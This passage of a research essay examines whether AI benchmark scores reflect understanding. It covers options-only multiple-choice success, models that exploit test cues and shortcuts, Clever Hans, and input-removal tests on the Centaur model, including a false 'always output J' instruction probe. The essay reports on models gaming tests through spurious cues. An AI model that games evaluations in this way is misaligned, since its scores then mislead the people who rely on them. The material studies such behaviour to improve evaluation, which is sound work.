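MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, which makes guessing less effective, but its options reveal more about which answer is correct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that options written by language models make this problem worse. Correcting a test may not help either. On HellaSwag, a test in which the system picks the most sensible ending for a short text, the trained model got 87% from the endings alone. On GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the test, it got 93%.

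These figures show how much a system could get from the options alone, which may be more than it normally gets from them. Before its training on options, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro with the questions hidden. But the higher figure is more relevant for a system trained to select options, because such training rewards using any clue that leads to correct answers, which is how spurious rewards arise.

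Subtracting one score from the other also doesn't show how often a model used the question. A model that gets 90% with the questions and 50% without may still have used the question on every item. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) tried to separate the influence of the question from that of the options in each pick. They measured how far a model's first choice was ahead of its second, both with the question and with a blank in its place. If the lead in log-probability is 0.8 with the question and 0.7 without it, the options account for 0.7 of the lead and the question for only 0.1. The options had the larger share in roughly 20–40% of picks when the models could see the whole list of answers, and in about 50–60% when they scored each answer separately. Larger models generally depended less on the options when scoring answers separately, but not consistently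 when they saw the whole list. The models were from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

### Whether picking from the options can be real inference

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a model that succeeds without seeing the question has not necessarily used a shortcut. They gave 12 newer models only the answer options from three tests, and every model did well above chance. GPT-5, for example, got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason in writing improved their scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and test.

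The researchers then read 180 samples of this reasoning from three of the models on ARC. Some of it was shallow, as when one model preferred 1.5 to the other numbers because it looked the "messiest". But models also recalled relevant facts, rejected false options, such as that rabbits eat mice, or guessed what the missing question was and answered that. When a model guessed at the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then picked the right answer, but only 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one.

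Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, and Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat it only as soft evidence. It did pass some checks, including one in which GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. The models may also have seen these public questions in pretraining, although none of the guessed questions matched the original word for word.

If the reasoning is roughly accurate, options-only success affects the evidence for two of the four levels differently. It weakens the score as evidence that the system is following the task, since the system can answer without the information the task is about. But it doesn't count against a grasp of the subject matter, and may even be weak evidence for it. Someone who sees "coal", "oil", "natural gas" and "wind" and works out that the question was about renewable energy must know something about energy.

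*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives some support to this distinction. It reports that models do much better on questions whose answers they can also pick from the options alone. But when the tool considered how the models had found the answer and flagged only shortcuts, accuracy on the flagged questions was slightly lower than on the rest. Models may therefore do better on many of the questions they can answer from the options because those questions are easy, not because clues inflate the scores.

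A judge can sometimes tell the two kinds of success apart by editing an option. In one ARC question, the best demonstration of a reaction that gives off heat is a car engine, and the wrong answers are a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, a Gemini model picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the right answer to a kitchen item, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out. A model working from chemistry would not have switched to the glass bottle.

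### Taking the options away

The opposite check is to ask the question without the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 language models on 15 sets of questions in five formats.

| What the model sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Only the options | Reasons, then picks |
| The question and the options together | Reasons, then picks |
| Only the question | Reasons, then writes its own answer |
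| The question first, the options later | Reasons without the options, then picks at once |
| The question and options, one of them replaced by "none of the above" | Reasons, then picks |

Reasoning models usually write out long reasoning before they answer, because their makers trained them to. They can't pick an option immediately, so Raman and colleagues let most of them reason again after the options appeared.

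Models should do somewhat better with options because they can guess. If a model answers a share f of the questions correctly without options, guessing among n options on the rest would raise its score to f + (1 − f)/n. Raman and colleagues call anything above this exploitation. For example, a model that gets 60% without options should get 70% with four, so if it gets 90%, exploitation accounts for 20 points.

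The surplus was positive for nearly every model and tended to be larger for reasoning models. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. Small mistakes account for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. In those cases, the model made a small mistake, saw that its answer wasn't on the list, and chose the nearest option. Strict marking may also explain some of the gap, because the program that marked the answers given without options counted a number as wrong if it had extra digits that were incorrect.

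When models did all their reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they could answer without options. This suggests that anyone who has to use a multiple-choice test can take the easy precaution of showing the options only after the system has committed to an answer.

Including "none of the above" as an option tests something slightly different. On four-option questions, it replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. A system that has worked out the answer should reject the other options when that answer is missing, while a system that looks for the most plausible option will tend to pick a wrong one. Most models scored lower in this format, typically by 2 to 15 points. One version of DeepSeek R1 chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was right, and 85% of its choices of that option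 were correct. This suggests that it often picked a wrong answer when the right one was missing, but that it didn't choose "none of the above" just because of the phrase. Models do favor the phrase when they have little else to go on. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time, apparently because they suspected a trick.

A test can also keep the options and make the list longer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes pooling the options of several questions into one shared list. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88.7% to 81.2%, while the weaker Gemma 4 26B dropped from 51.1% to 37.6%. The loss of lucky guesses can explain all of Gemma's drop, even though it was the larger one. Corrected for guessing, Gemma's 51.1% corresponds to knowing about 35% of the answers. Gemini's 88.7% corresponds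 to about 85%, so guessing doesn't explain roughly four points of its drop.

Free answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones, but Chandak and colleagues found that a second language model could mark them accurately by comparing each with the official answer. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured the model's agreement with a program that checks answers exactly, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a small model scored 0.97. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored only 0.26, mostly because the model under test got credit for problems it could not solve without options.

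### Shortcuts in free answers

Removing the options doesn't remove every shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* examined 11 models' free-form answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. According to its detector, a panel of language models, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from guessing, numerical search or trying out candidates. One problem was to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes around it until it found six with the right product.

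Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the problem was for. Someone who only needed the primes would call it a sensible method, but it is poor evidence that the model could do the number theory the problem was meant to require.

The paper treats its percentages as lower bounds, because the detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. That reasoning works only if shortcuts are common. If 10% of correct answers came from shortcuts, a detector with those error rates would flag about 21%. The percentages could therefore be too high for some models and too low for others.

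A second experiment depends less on the exact percentages. The researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them say they couldn't solve a problem. Under the strictest instructions, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the drop in correct answers came from solutions that the detector classified as shortcuts. If the models could have derived those answers but had searched for them instead, the share of proper derivations should have risen.

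### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Researchers can also find out what a score depends on by writing questions whose answers nobody could know. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. A physician invented a gland called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook and wrote exam questions from it, 488 in all, with four options each.

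The researchers gave the questions to a range of language models without showing them the textbooks, and the models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who also hadn't seen the textbooks each scored 27% on a sample of 100 questions. According to the correction for guessing, the models would have known about 52% of the answers and the physicians about 3%, although neither group could have known about the Glianorex.

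The researchers looked more closely at one model, DeepSeek-V3. It got 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the options, or about 60% and 29% after correction. So roughly half of its apparent knowledge remained without the questions. Its written reasoning contained some familiar exam tactics, such as choosing the most specific answer or the one that sounded most like a proper exam answer. The reasoning also contained made-up facts about the gland and the assumption that the gland's diseases would behave like real autoimmune diseases. That assumption was often wrong but sometimes led to the right answer, and a doctor could reasonably try it.

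The physicians had the same medical knowledge, and it didn't help them. They said that the questions relied on invented terms and mostly called for recall, so they guessed. The models must have been using something that the physicians missed. They may be good at recognising how other language models word a right answer. Griot and colleagues shuffled the answers and used two different models as writers, among other precautions. They think such biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap because the physicians scored so low. But people would also score low if only models could detect the clues. Using two writers doesn't rule this out, because both are language models. A better test, which the researchers recommend, would use real medical findings published after the models' training ended.

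The study shows that a model can get 64% on professional-looking questions without knowing the subject, at least when a language model wrote the questions. It doesn't show that these models lack medical knowledge. Models that did better on a real medical exam also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, which could reflect skill at taking tests, a better command of general medicine, or both. Anyone judging a model by its score on such a test should first find out who wrote the wrong answers.

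### How far a score should change the verdict

Bayes's rule gives a way to combine evidence of this kind with what the judge believed beforehand. If U means that the system understands the subject, then

P(U | result) = P(result | U) × P(U) / [P(result | U) × P(U) + P(result | not U) × P(not U)]

In an invented example, a judge starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance that a system understands chemistry. The system then gets a high score on familiar questions. A system that understands chemistry would do so 95% of the time, but one that has only learned shortcuts from thousands of similar questions would do so 90% of the time. The new probability is

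(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.19/0.91 ≈ 21%

The excellent score has barely changed the judge's opinion, because the result was almost as likely either way. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, here 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

A system is likely to score well without understanding when the problems are familiar. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need several steps of reasoning to solve a fourth problem, while the model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one much as a person repeats a practised movement.

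A shortcut that works on one test will probably work on others of the same kind, so high scores on several such tests are not independent evidence. Ten high scores would raise the probability from 20% to 30% if they were independent, so the real increase would be smaller.

Now suppose that the system also passes a transfer test, on problems that need the same chemistry but look nothing like the training questions. Suppose too that a system that understands would pass 70% of the time, and one with only shortcuts 10% of the time. The pass raises the probability that the system understands from 21% to about 65%. If the system had failed, the probability would have dropped to about 8%. Even a system that understands would fail this harder test fairly often, but the result is much stronger evidence than the score on the familiar questions.

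The judge has to estimate these likelihoods. If a shortcut would in fact pass the transfer test 60% of the time, the same success would raise the probability only to about 24%. Hiding the question and removing the options both help the judge estimate how well a system could do without understanding. When a system scores nearly as well with the question hidden, the judge should assume that a high score was likely even without understanding.

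### Benny's rules

People can also get high scores for the wrong reasons. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a 12-year-old boy whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. He had spent about four years in a programme in which children worked alone through printed exercises, many of which involved filling in a blank or circling the right answer. An aide marked the work against a key, and a pupil who got at least 80% moved on. Benny had completed more units than almost anyone else in his class.

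Erlwanger talked to him and found that many of his rules were wrong. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a point, so 2/10 became 1.2. 4/11 and 11/4 both became 1.5, which didn't bother him. When he multiplied decimals, he correctly gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers he was multiplying had in total, so he got 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. But he used the same rule for addition and got 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07, an error that an exercise on multiplication could not have revealed.

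He also passed by working out what the answer key would accept. When too many of his answers were marked wrong, he looked for a pattern in the right ones and changed his own to fit. He had noticed, correctly, that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal although the key accepted only one of them, and he concluded that his other rejected answers were also right, just written differently. He agreed that finding answers was like a game and called it "a wild goose chase".

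Benny wrote many of his answers himself, so he wasn't trained only to choose among given answers, but the feedback was similar because it depended only on whether his answer matched the expected one. Erlwanger blamed the programme for rewarding correct answers however a pupil had reached them. One boy's case can't show how common the problem was, but it does show that a pupil can pass tests for years and still seriously misunderstand the material, and that a few well-chosen questions can uncover this. When asked for 0.3 + 0.4 and then for 3/10 + 4/10, Benny answered 0.07 and 0.7, and saw no conflict because the second sum had no decimals in it.

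His rules were also hard to dislodge. Erlwanger gave him extra lessons twice a week, and five weeks after they ended Benny still thought that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. Measuring things did begin to trouble him. He found that his height and his friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, came to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. He could explain away an answer in the key as another way of writing his own, but he couldn't do that with a measurement.

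### Wrong answers that reveal wrong ideas

A multiple-choice test can catch a pupil like Benny if one of the wrong answers is the one his rule would produce. For 0.3 + 0.4, the options 0.7, 0.07, 0.12 and 7 would separate a pupil who counts decimal places from one who multiplies instead of adding. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, note that these wrong answers, called distractors, are supposed to test for misunderstandings, although many tests for language models fall short of educators' standards for writing distractors.

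The best-known test of this kind is the Force Concept Inventory, which the physics educators David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. Its questions need no calculation, and the wrong answers are common student beliefs about motion. In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car. Many students choose the answer that the truck exerts the greater force, but by Newton's third law the two forces are equal. A student can be good at putting numbers into formulas and still get this wrong.

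Students with such beliefs may do worse than chance. If a student gets 10% on questions with five options, the correction for guessing gives a known share of −12.5%. Nobody can know a negative share of the answers, but if the test is long enough to rule out bad luck, the result shows that the student is consistently following a wrong idea rather than guessing. A right answer on a test like this is also stronger evidence of understanding, because it counts against a particular misunderstanding that would have led to a different choice.

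These advantages are smaller with language models. The Force Concept Inventory has been in use for decades, so a model's pretraining data may have included its questions and discussions of them, in which case the model would be succeeding on familiar items. Wrong picks are also less informative. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (Raman and colleagues, 2026 version) found that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. A student who picks 0.07 has probably counted decimal places. A model may have made some other mistake, failed to find its answer on the list, and chosen 0.07 for reasons unrelated to decimals. To find out where a model went wrong, a judge should have it work the problem before showing it any options.

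## Removing or contradicting the instructions

One input-removal test gives a model the answer options without the question. A model that relies on the question should then score no better than chance. Researchers have recently argued over such tests on Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in experiments. The basic method is more than a century old, and a psychologist developed much of it while testing a horse.

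### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin, believed he had taught his horse Hans to read, count and calculate. Hans answered by tapping a hoof and got a piece of bread or carrot when he was right. A commission that examined the horse in 1904 found no trickery. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes the experiments that explained how Hans did it.

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the sum. They then repeated the problem when both men knew the answer.

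| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures. Across the series, Hans got 90–100% right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% right otherwise. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

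Pfungst then used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in only two of the 35 in which he couldn't. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain his failures. In another 11 trials, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had managed to look, and Hans got two of those right.

Removing information completely was difficult. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of the 108 trials with them, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen round the edge. Hans was right in 72% of those trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing, which made it look as if Hans didn't need to see. In another test, Hans gave the right day of the week for four of 14 dates, although the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing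 there, knew those four.

Hans needed to see the questioner's head move. Without knowing it, questioners leaned slightly forward after asking, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst reports that he could control the horse's answers by making these movements deliberately and make Hans fail by suppressing them.

In most of these experiments, Pfungst kept the problem and removed the cue, but he also did the reverse. Von Osten thought Hans could hear a question spoken only inwardly, so Pfungst tried not asking the question at all, and Hans answered just as well. This showed that Hans could do without the question, but Pfungst had to remove the cue to show what Hans was using instead. The rewards had never distinguished between following the cue and solving the problem, since Hans would have received the same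 amount of carrot for either.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and turned each person's session into text. In a gardening experiment, the text begins with the instructions, which are to learn which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. The text then describes the trials. In one, the participant sees a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, presses J to reject it and gets no points, then learns that planting it would have earned 50.

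Binz and colleagues used these texts to fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had pretrained. They trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions or the descriptions of trials. This is option-selection training, but unusually, the "right" choice is whatever the participant chose, even if it was a bad one.

Binz and colleagues measured success by the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. For people whose data they had kept out of the training, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

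Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from those in its training. In one, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of a familiar task, and Centaur's loss was 0.51 to Llama's 0.63. In another, participants had three options instead of the two in the most similar training experiments, and Centaur's loss was 0.42 to Llama's 0.62. Centaur also did better on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training.

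Centaur was presented as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition, and much of the criticism has been about that claim. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that it proposes no mechanisms of thought. They argue that, with suitable data, such a model could equally well learn to predict creatures whose memories became easier to recall over time. They also point out that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments, and that many of the original participants saw pictures or responded under time pressure. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's.

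Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of one well-known task without training them on it. In some cases, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that matching human choices does not show that a system chooses the way people do, just as an aeroplane's flight does not show that it works like a bird.

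These are reasonable objections to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but they don't settle whether it follows the task it has been given. A system could do that and still work very differently from a person.

### Taking the task away

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating information about the task from the record of a participant's earlier choices. When they removed the task information, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models. When they removed the earlier choices on other tasks, it did worse than those models. They suggest that Centaur may have learned a shortcut based on patterns in people's sequences of choices.

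Centaur might still have been able to infer the task from some of the remaining text. To try to rule this out, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) took the four tasks where Centaur had the largest advantage over the specialised models and altered their text in three ways.

| Change | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it still beat the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
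| Instructions removed | The description of the trials, including the choices | 4 of 4 |
| All context removed | Only the participant's choices | 2 of 4 |
| False instruction | The description of the trials, with an order always to output J | 4 of 4 |

Liu and Ding reasoned that if Centaur understood and followed the task, its predictions in the first two conditions should be near chance and worse than those of the specialised models. With the false instruction, it should output J every time and so predict people's choices badly. Instead, it beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false one. In each of these two conditions, it also beat the original Llama on two tasks.

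On every task, Centaur still did better with the full text than with any of the three altered versions. Liu and Ding accept that this makes Centaur sensitive to context, but add that the full text may have helped because it looked more like the training material. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. One possible cue is whether a participant tends to repeat the last choice or switch.

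Press accounts have described the false instruction inaccurately. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. The instruction in the paper begins "You must always output the character J". It applies whenever the marker that precedes a choice appears, and it overrides all other rules. Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices people had actually made, not whether it answered exam questions correctly.

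Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, also quoted in Live Science, notes that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and that Centaur did best with its context intact. He thinks their results shift the burden of proof but do not refute the wider project.

### Why ignoring a false instruction can be right

Centaur's job is to predict a participant's choices, and the text shows what that participant has chosen so far. This weakens what looks like the most decisive of the three tests, the false instruction, from which a system cannot infer the true task. Suppose a participant has pressed I ten times and J ten times, although the instruction at the top says always to press J. A person asked to predict the next choice would conclude that the participant is ignoring the instruction, and would not be certain that the next choice will be J.

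Centaur was trained only to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions. The first choice in each session would be a fairer test, because no earlier choices contradict the instruction. Liu and Ding compare average performance on each task, which doesn't show what Centaur did on those first choices.

Removing the instructions has a different weakness because they may be redundant. The gardening trials mention trees, gardens, points, and what the participant would have earned by planting. A reader who had never seen the instructions could work out that the aim was to plant trees that earn points. A system that understood the instructions perfectly might therefore do almost as well without them, and its result would look much like that of a system that had never made use of them.

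### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, set out to find which parts of the text matter. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur and tested eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 27 experiments in which the number of options was clear. They used four versions of the text:

- the original;
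- the trials without the instructions;
- the trials with their content masked, so that "85 points" became "some points", and with the instructions cut down to a list of the possible responses;
- only the list of possible responses and the participant's earlier choices.

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, they calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing was left after each removal:

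R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from giving each option the same probability. R is 1 if the removal costs nothing and 0 if it brings the model down to chance. Suppose that a model has a loss of 0.50 on a task with two options, and that this rises to 0.53 without the instructions. Since ln 2 is about 0.693,

R = (0.693 − 0.53) / (0.693 − 0.50) = 0.163/0.193 ≈ 0.84

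The model has kept 84% of its advantage over guessing, which was also the average Oh and Gobet found when they removed the instructions.

| Text given to the eight smaller models | Average R |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Content of trials masked | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

Masking what participants had seen, and what had happened after each choice, accounted for 75.7% of the total drop, compared with 12.5% for removing the instructions. The order was the same in all eight models. The masked text kept the layout of the original, so the models can't have been relying mainly on where words appeared. Oh and Gobet masked the stimuli and the outcomes together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

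A negative R means a model did worse than guessing, which happens when it is confident and wrong. For example, if a model gives one of two options a probability of 90%, and people choose each option half the time, its loss is about 1.20. If its original loss was 0.50, R is about −2.6. A model that gave both options 50% after the information was removed would have an R of 0. So the negative averages show that the models kept making confident predictions without the information that would have justified them.

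Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people had picked the odd one out from sets of three objects, and the sets were unrelated to each other. Shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In the other, people had chosen between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions, as it should. This is evidence against the models using the same sequence-based shortcut everywhere, although it comes from only two experiments.

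### Whether the smaller models can clear Centaur

These averages come from models with at most a fifth of Centaur's parameters. The smaller models predict new participants about as well as Centaur does, but systems can perform equally well while using different information, which is why researchers run input-removal tests. Model size also mattered much more on experiments outside the training data, where larger models did clearly better. The results from the smaller models therefore make it more plausible that Centaur uses the content of the trials, but they can't establish it.

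Oh and Gobet also tested the removals on their own reproduction of Centaur, which is more direct evidence. The table shows the reproduction's losses on Liu and Ding's four tasks, along with the losses from guessing evenly among the options and from the specialised models.

| Task | Original text | No instructions | Content masked | Earlier choices only | Guessing | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
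| Choosing among 30 options with related payoffs | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
| Judging a value from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Gardening | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Learning several related reward tasks | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Removing the instructions made little difference on any of the four tasks, which agrees with Liu and Ding. It made no difference on the gardening task, while masking the trees and points brought Centaur down to chance. So on that task, Centaur's whole advantage over guessing came from the content of the trials.

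The gardening row also shows a problem with using the specialised models as a standard. The specialised model's loss of 0.91 is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Centaur could therefore beat it without using any information about the task or the participant, so beating it is no evidence of a shortcut. By definition, an input-removal test should compare the result with chance, but Liu and Ding mainly compared Centaur with the specialised models.

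On the other three tasks, though, Centaur still predicted better than chance from the earlier choices alone. On two of them R was about 0.5, so Centaur kept around half of its advantage. This supports Xie and Zhu's finding that choice history can account for much of the predictive accuracy.

Over all 27 experiments, the reproduced Centaur's losses give average values of R close to those of the smaller models, at about 0.9 without instructions and −0.2 both with the content masked and with only the earlier choices. A few very bad results pull the last two averages down. In one experiment with two options, masking the content raised the loss from 0.50 to 2.07, which makes R about −7. The medians, which such cases affect less, were nearly 0.5 with the content masked and about 0.25 with only the earlier choices. Oh and Gobet are right that choice history is not enough to explain Centaur's performance,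 but the negative averages understate how useful that history usually is.

Using choice history isn't necessarily a shortcut either. If someone playing two slot machines has chosen the same one ten times in a row, that machine has probably been paying out. The choices are indirect evidence of the outcomes, and anyone trying to predict this player should use them. A model that only copied the player would be taking a shortcut if its task were to find the better machine.

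Some evidence suggests that the instructions matter when the trials don't make the task clear. In an experiment about finding routes through an imaginary subway, removing the instructions raised the reproduced Centaur's loss from 1.16 to 1.46. Guessing would give 1.61, so the model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. In two other experiments, the models did better with the content masked than with the full trials and no instructions. Oh and Gobet suggest that, without the instructions, the models may have processed the full trials as part of some other task.

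### Using the trials and following the instructions

The second of the four levels, following the task, requires a system to base its choices on the information that the task is about. In these experiments, that information includes both what participants saw and the instructions they received. The models clearly use what participants saw. On most tasks they hardly need the instructions, and nobody has shown that they would predict different choices if the instructions alone changed.

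How much this matters depends on the claim. A pigeon gets no written instructions, so it can do its task by pecking according to the tumour cells in the picture. Someone who says that a language model understands its instructions is claiming more. They would expect the model to act differently if the instructions asked for something different and everything else stayed the same.

Centaur's training did little to teach it to use the instructions. Participants in each experiment had mostly followed them, so the trials and the instructions pointed to the same choices. Except on tasks like the subway one, a model that used both would have had only a slightly lower loss than one that ignored the instructions. Ignoring them could therefore have been easy to learn, and would be hard to detect with the same kind of text.

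A better test would keep the trials the same and change the goal in the instructions. Researchers could tell half of the new participants to plant the trees that grow well and the other half to plant the ones that grow badly. Both halves would see the same trees and learn how well each one grew, but neither would receive points that might reveal the goal. A model that follows the instructions should predict opposite choices for the two halves once there is enough information about the trees.

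The researchers would have to hide the participants' earlier choices from the model, because those choices could reveal which half each participant was in. A model that didn't use the instructions would then have to make the same predictions for both halves. If participants in the two halves made opposite choices, its accuracy could be no better than chance on average.

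## Testing relations that were never trained

A pigeon is trained without instructions, so researchers can't test it by changing them. Psychologists who study animals and young children instead train a learner on one relation between two things, then test it on other relations that should follow from the first.

Most of this work uses matching-to-sample, the laboratory form of option-selection training. The learner sees or hears one item, the sample, and then picks another from several options. For example, a pigeon might get grain for pecking vertical lines after a red light and horizontal lines after a green one. A bird could score 95% either by learning that red and vertical lines belong together, roughly as a word belongs with a thing, or by learning only "after red, peck vertical", a rule that doesn't help when the vertical lines come first.

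### Reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity

In 1982 Murray Sidman and William Tailby proposed a way to tell the two apart, based on the mathematical definition of equivalence. Let a → b mean that the learner picks b when the sample is a. The learner treats the items as equivalent if its choices have three properties without further training:

- reflexivity: a → a for every item;
- symmetry: if a → b, then b → a;
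- transitivity: if a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Suppose a teacher trains a child to pick the right picture on hearing "cat", "dog" or "pig", and to pick the right printed word on hearing the same three words. The child has then never practised any of these tasks:

| Untrained task | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Match a picture or a printed word to an identical one | Reflexivity |
| See the picture and say "cat" | Symmetry |
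| See the printed word and say "cat" | Symmetry |
| See the picture and pick the printed word | Symmetry and transitivity together |
| See the printed word and pick the picture | Symmetry and transitivity together |

The child says the word instead of picking it because a menu of sounds would be awkward to use. The last two tasks test symmetry and transitivity together, because the child must go from the picture back to the spoken word and then to the print, or the reverse. To test transitivity alone, the teacher would train the child to match the spoken word to the picture and the picture to the print, then see whether the child picks the right print on hearing the word.

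The number of untrained relations grows quickly with the size of the class. A class of n items has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different items, and n − 1 trained links are enough to connect them all, which leaves (n − 1)² pairs untrained. For the three items above, that is four pairs. Sidman and Tailby used classes of four, each with the spoken name of a Greek letter and three printed letters. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* describes how eight children learned three links in each of three classes. These nine trained relations left 27 untrained ones, none of which would be in a lookup table of the trained pairs.

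Passing such tests is a modest form of transfer. A child could pass them without knowing that cats have claws, and Brandom would want to know what the child takes "cat" to imply and rule out. Failing them isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who takes an umbrella when it rains has no reason to expect rain whenever they see an umbrella, and nothing in the pigeon's training indicates that its rule should work in reverse.

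### A youth who learned to read

Sidman's laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital used matching-to-sample to find out what patients with brain damage understood when they could no longer speak or write clearly. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had suggested that people understand a printed word through its sound. If so, someone who had learned to connect both pictures and printed words with the same spoken words should be able to connect the pictures with the printed words. Sidman thought this theory was naive and expected the experiment to fail.

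*O primeiro experimento* (Sidman, 2009) reprints Sidman's 1971 report with a commentary. His subject was a 17-year-old with a severe intellectual disability who lived in an institution. The youth sat in front of nine windows arranged in a square. The sample appeared in the middle window or came from a loudspeaker, and the choices appeared in the other eight, so a guess had a 12.5% chance of being right. Each right choice earned him a chime of bells, a sweet and a one-cent coin.

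He could already pick the right picture for a spoken word, scoring 60% to 95% over four tests, and he named 85% of the pictures correctly. He could also tell the printed words apart, since he matched them to identical ones 95% of the time. But he did poorly at reading them aloud or matching them with pictures, and he picked the right printed word for a spoken one only 20% of the time.

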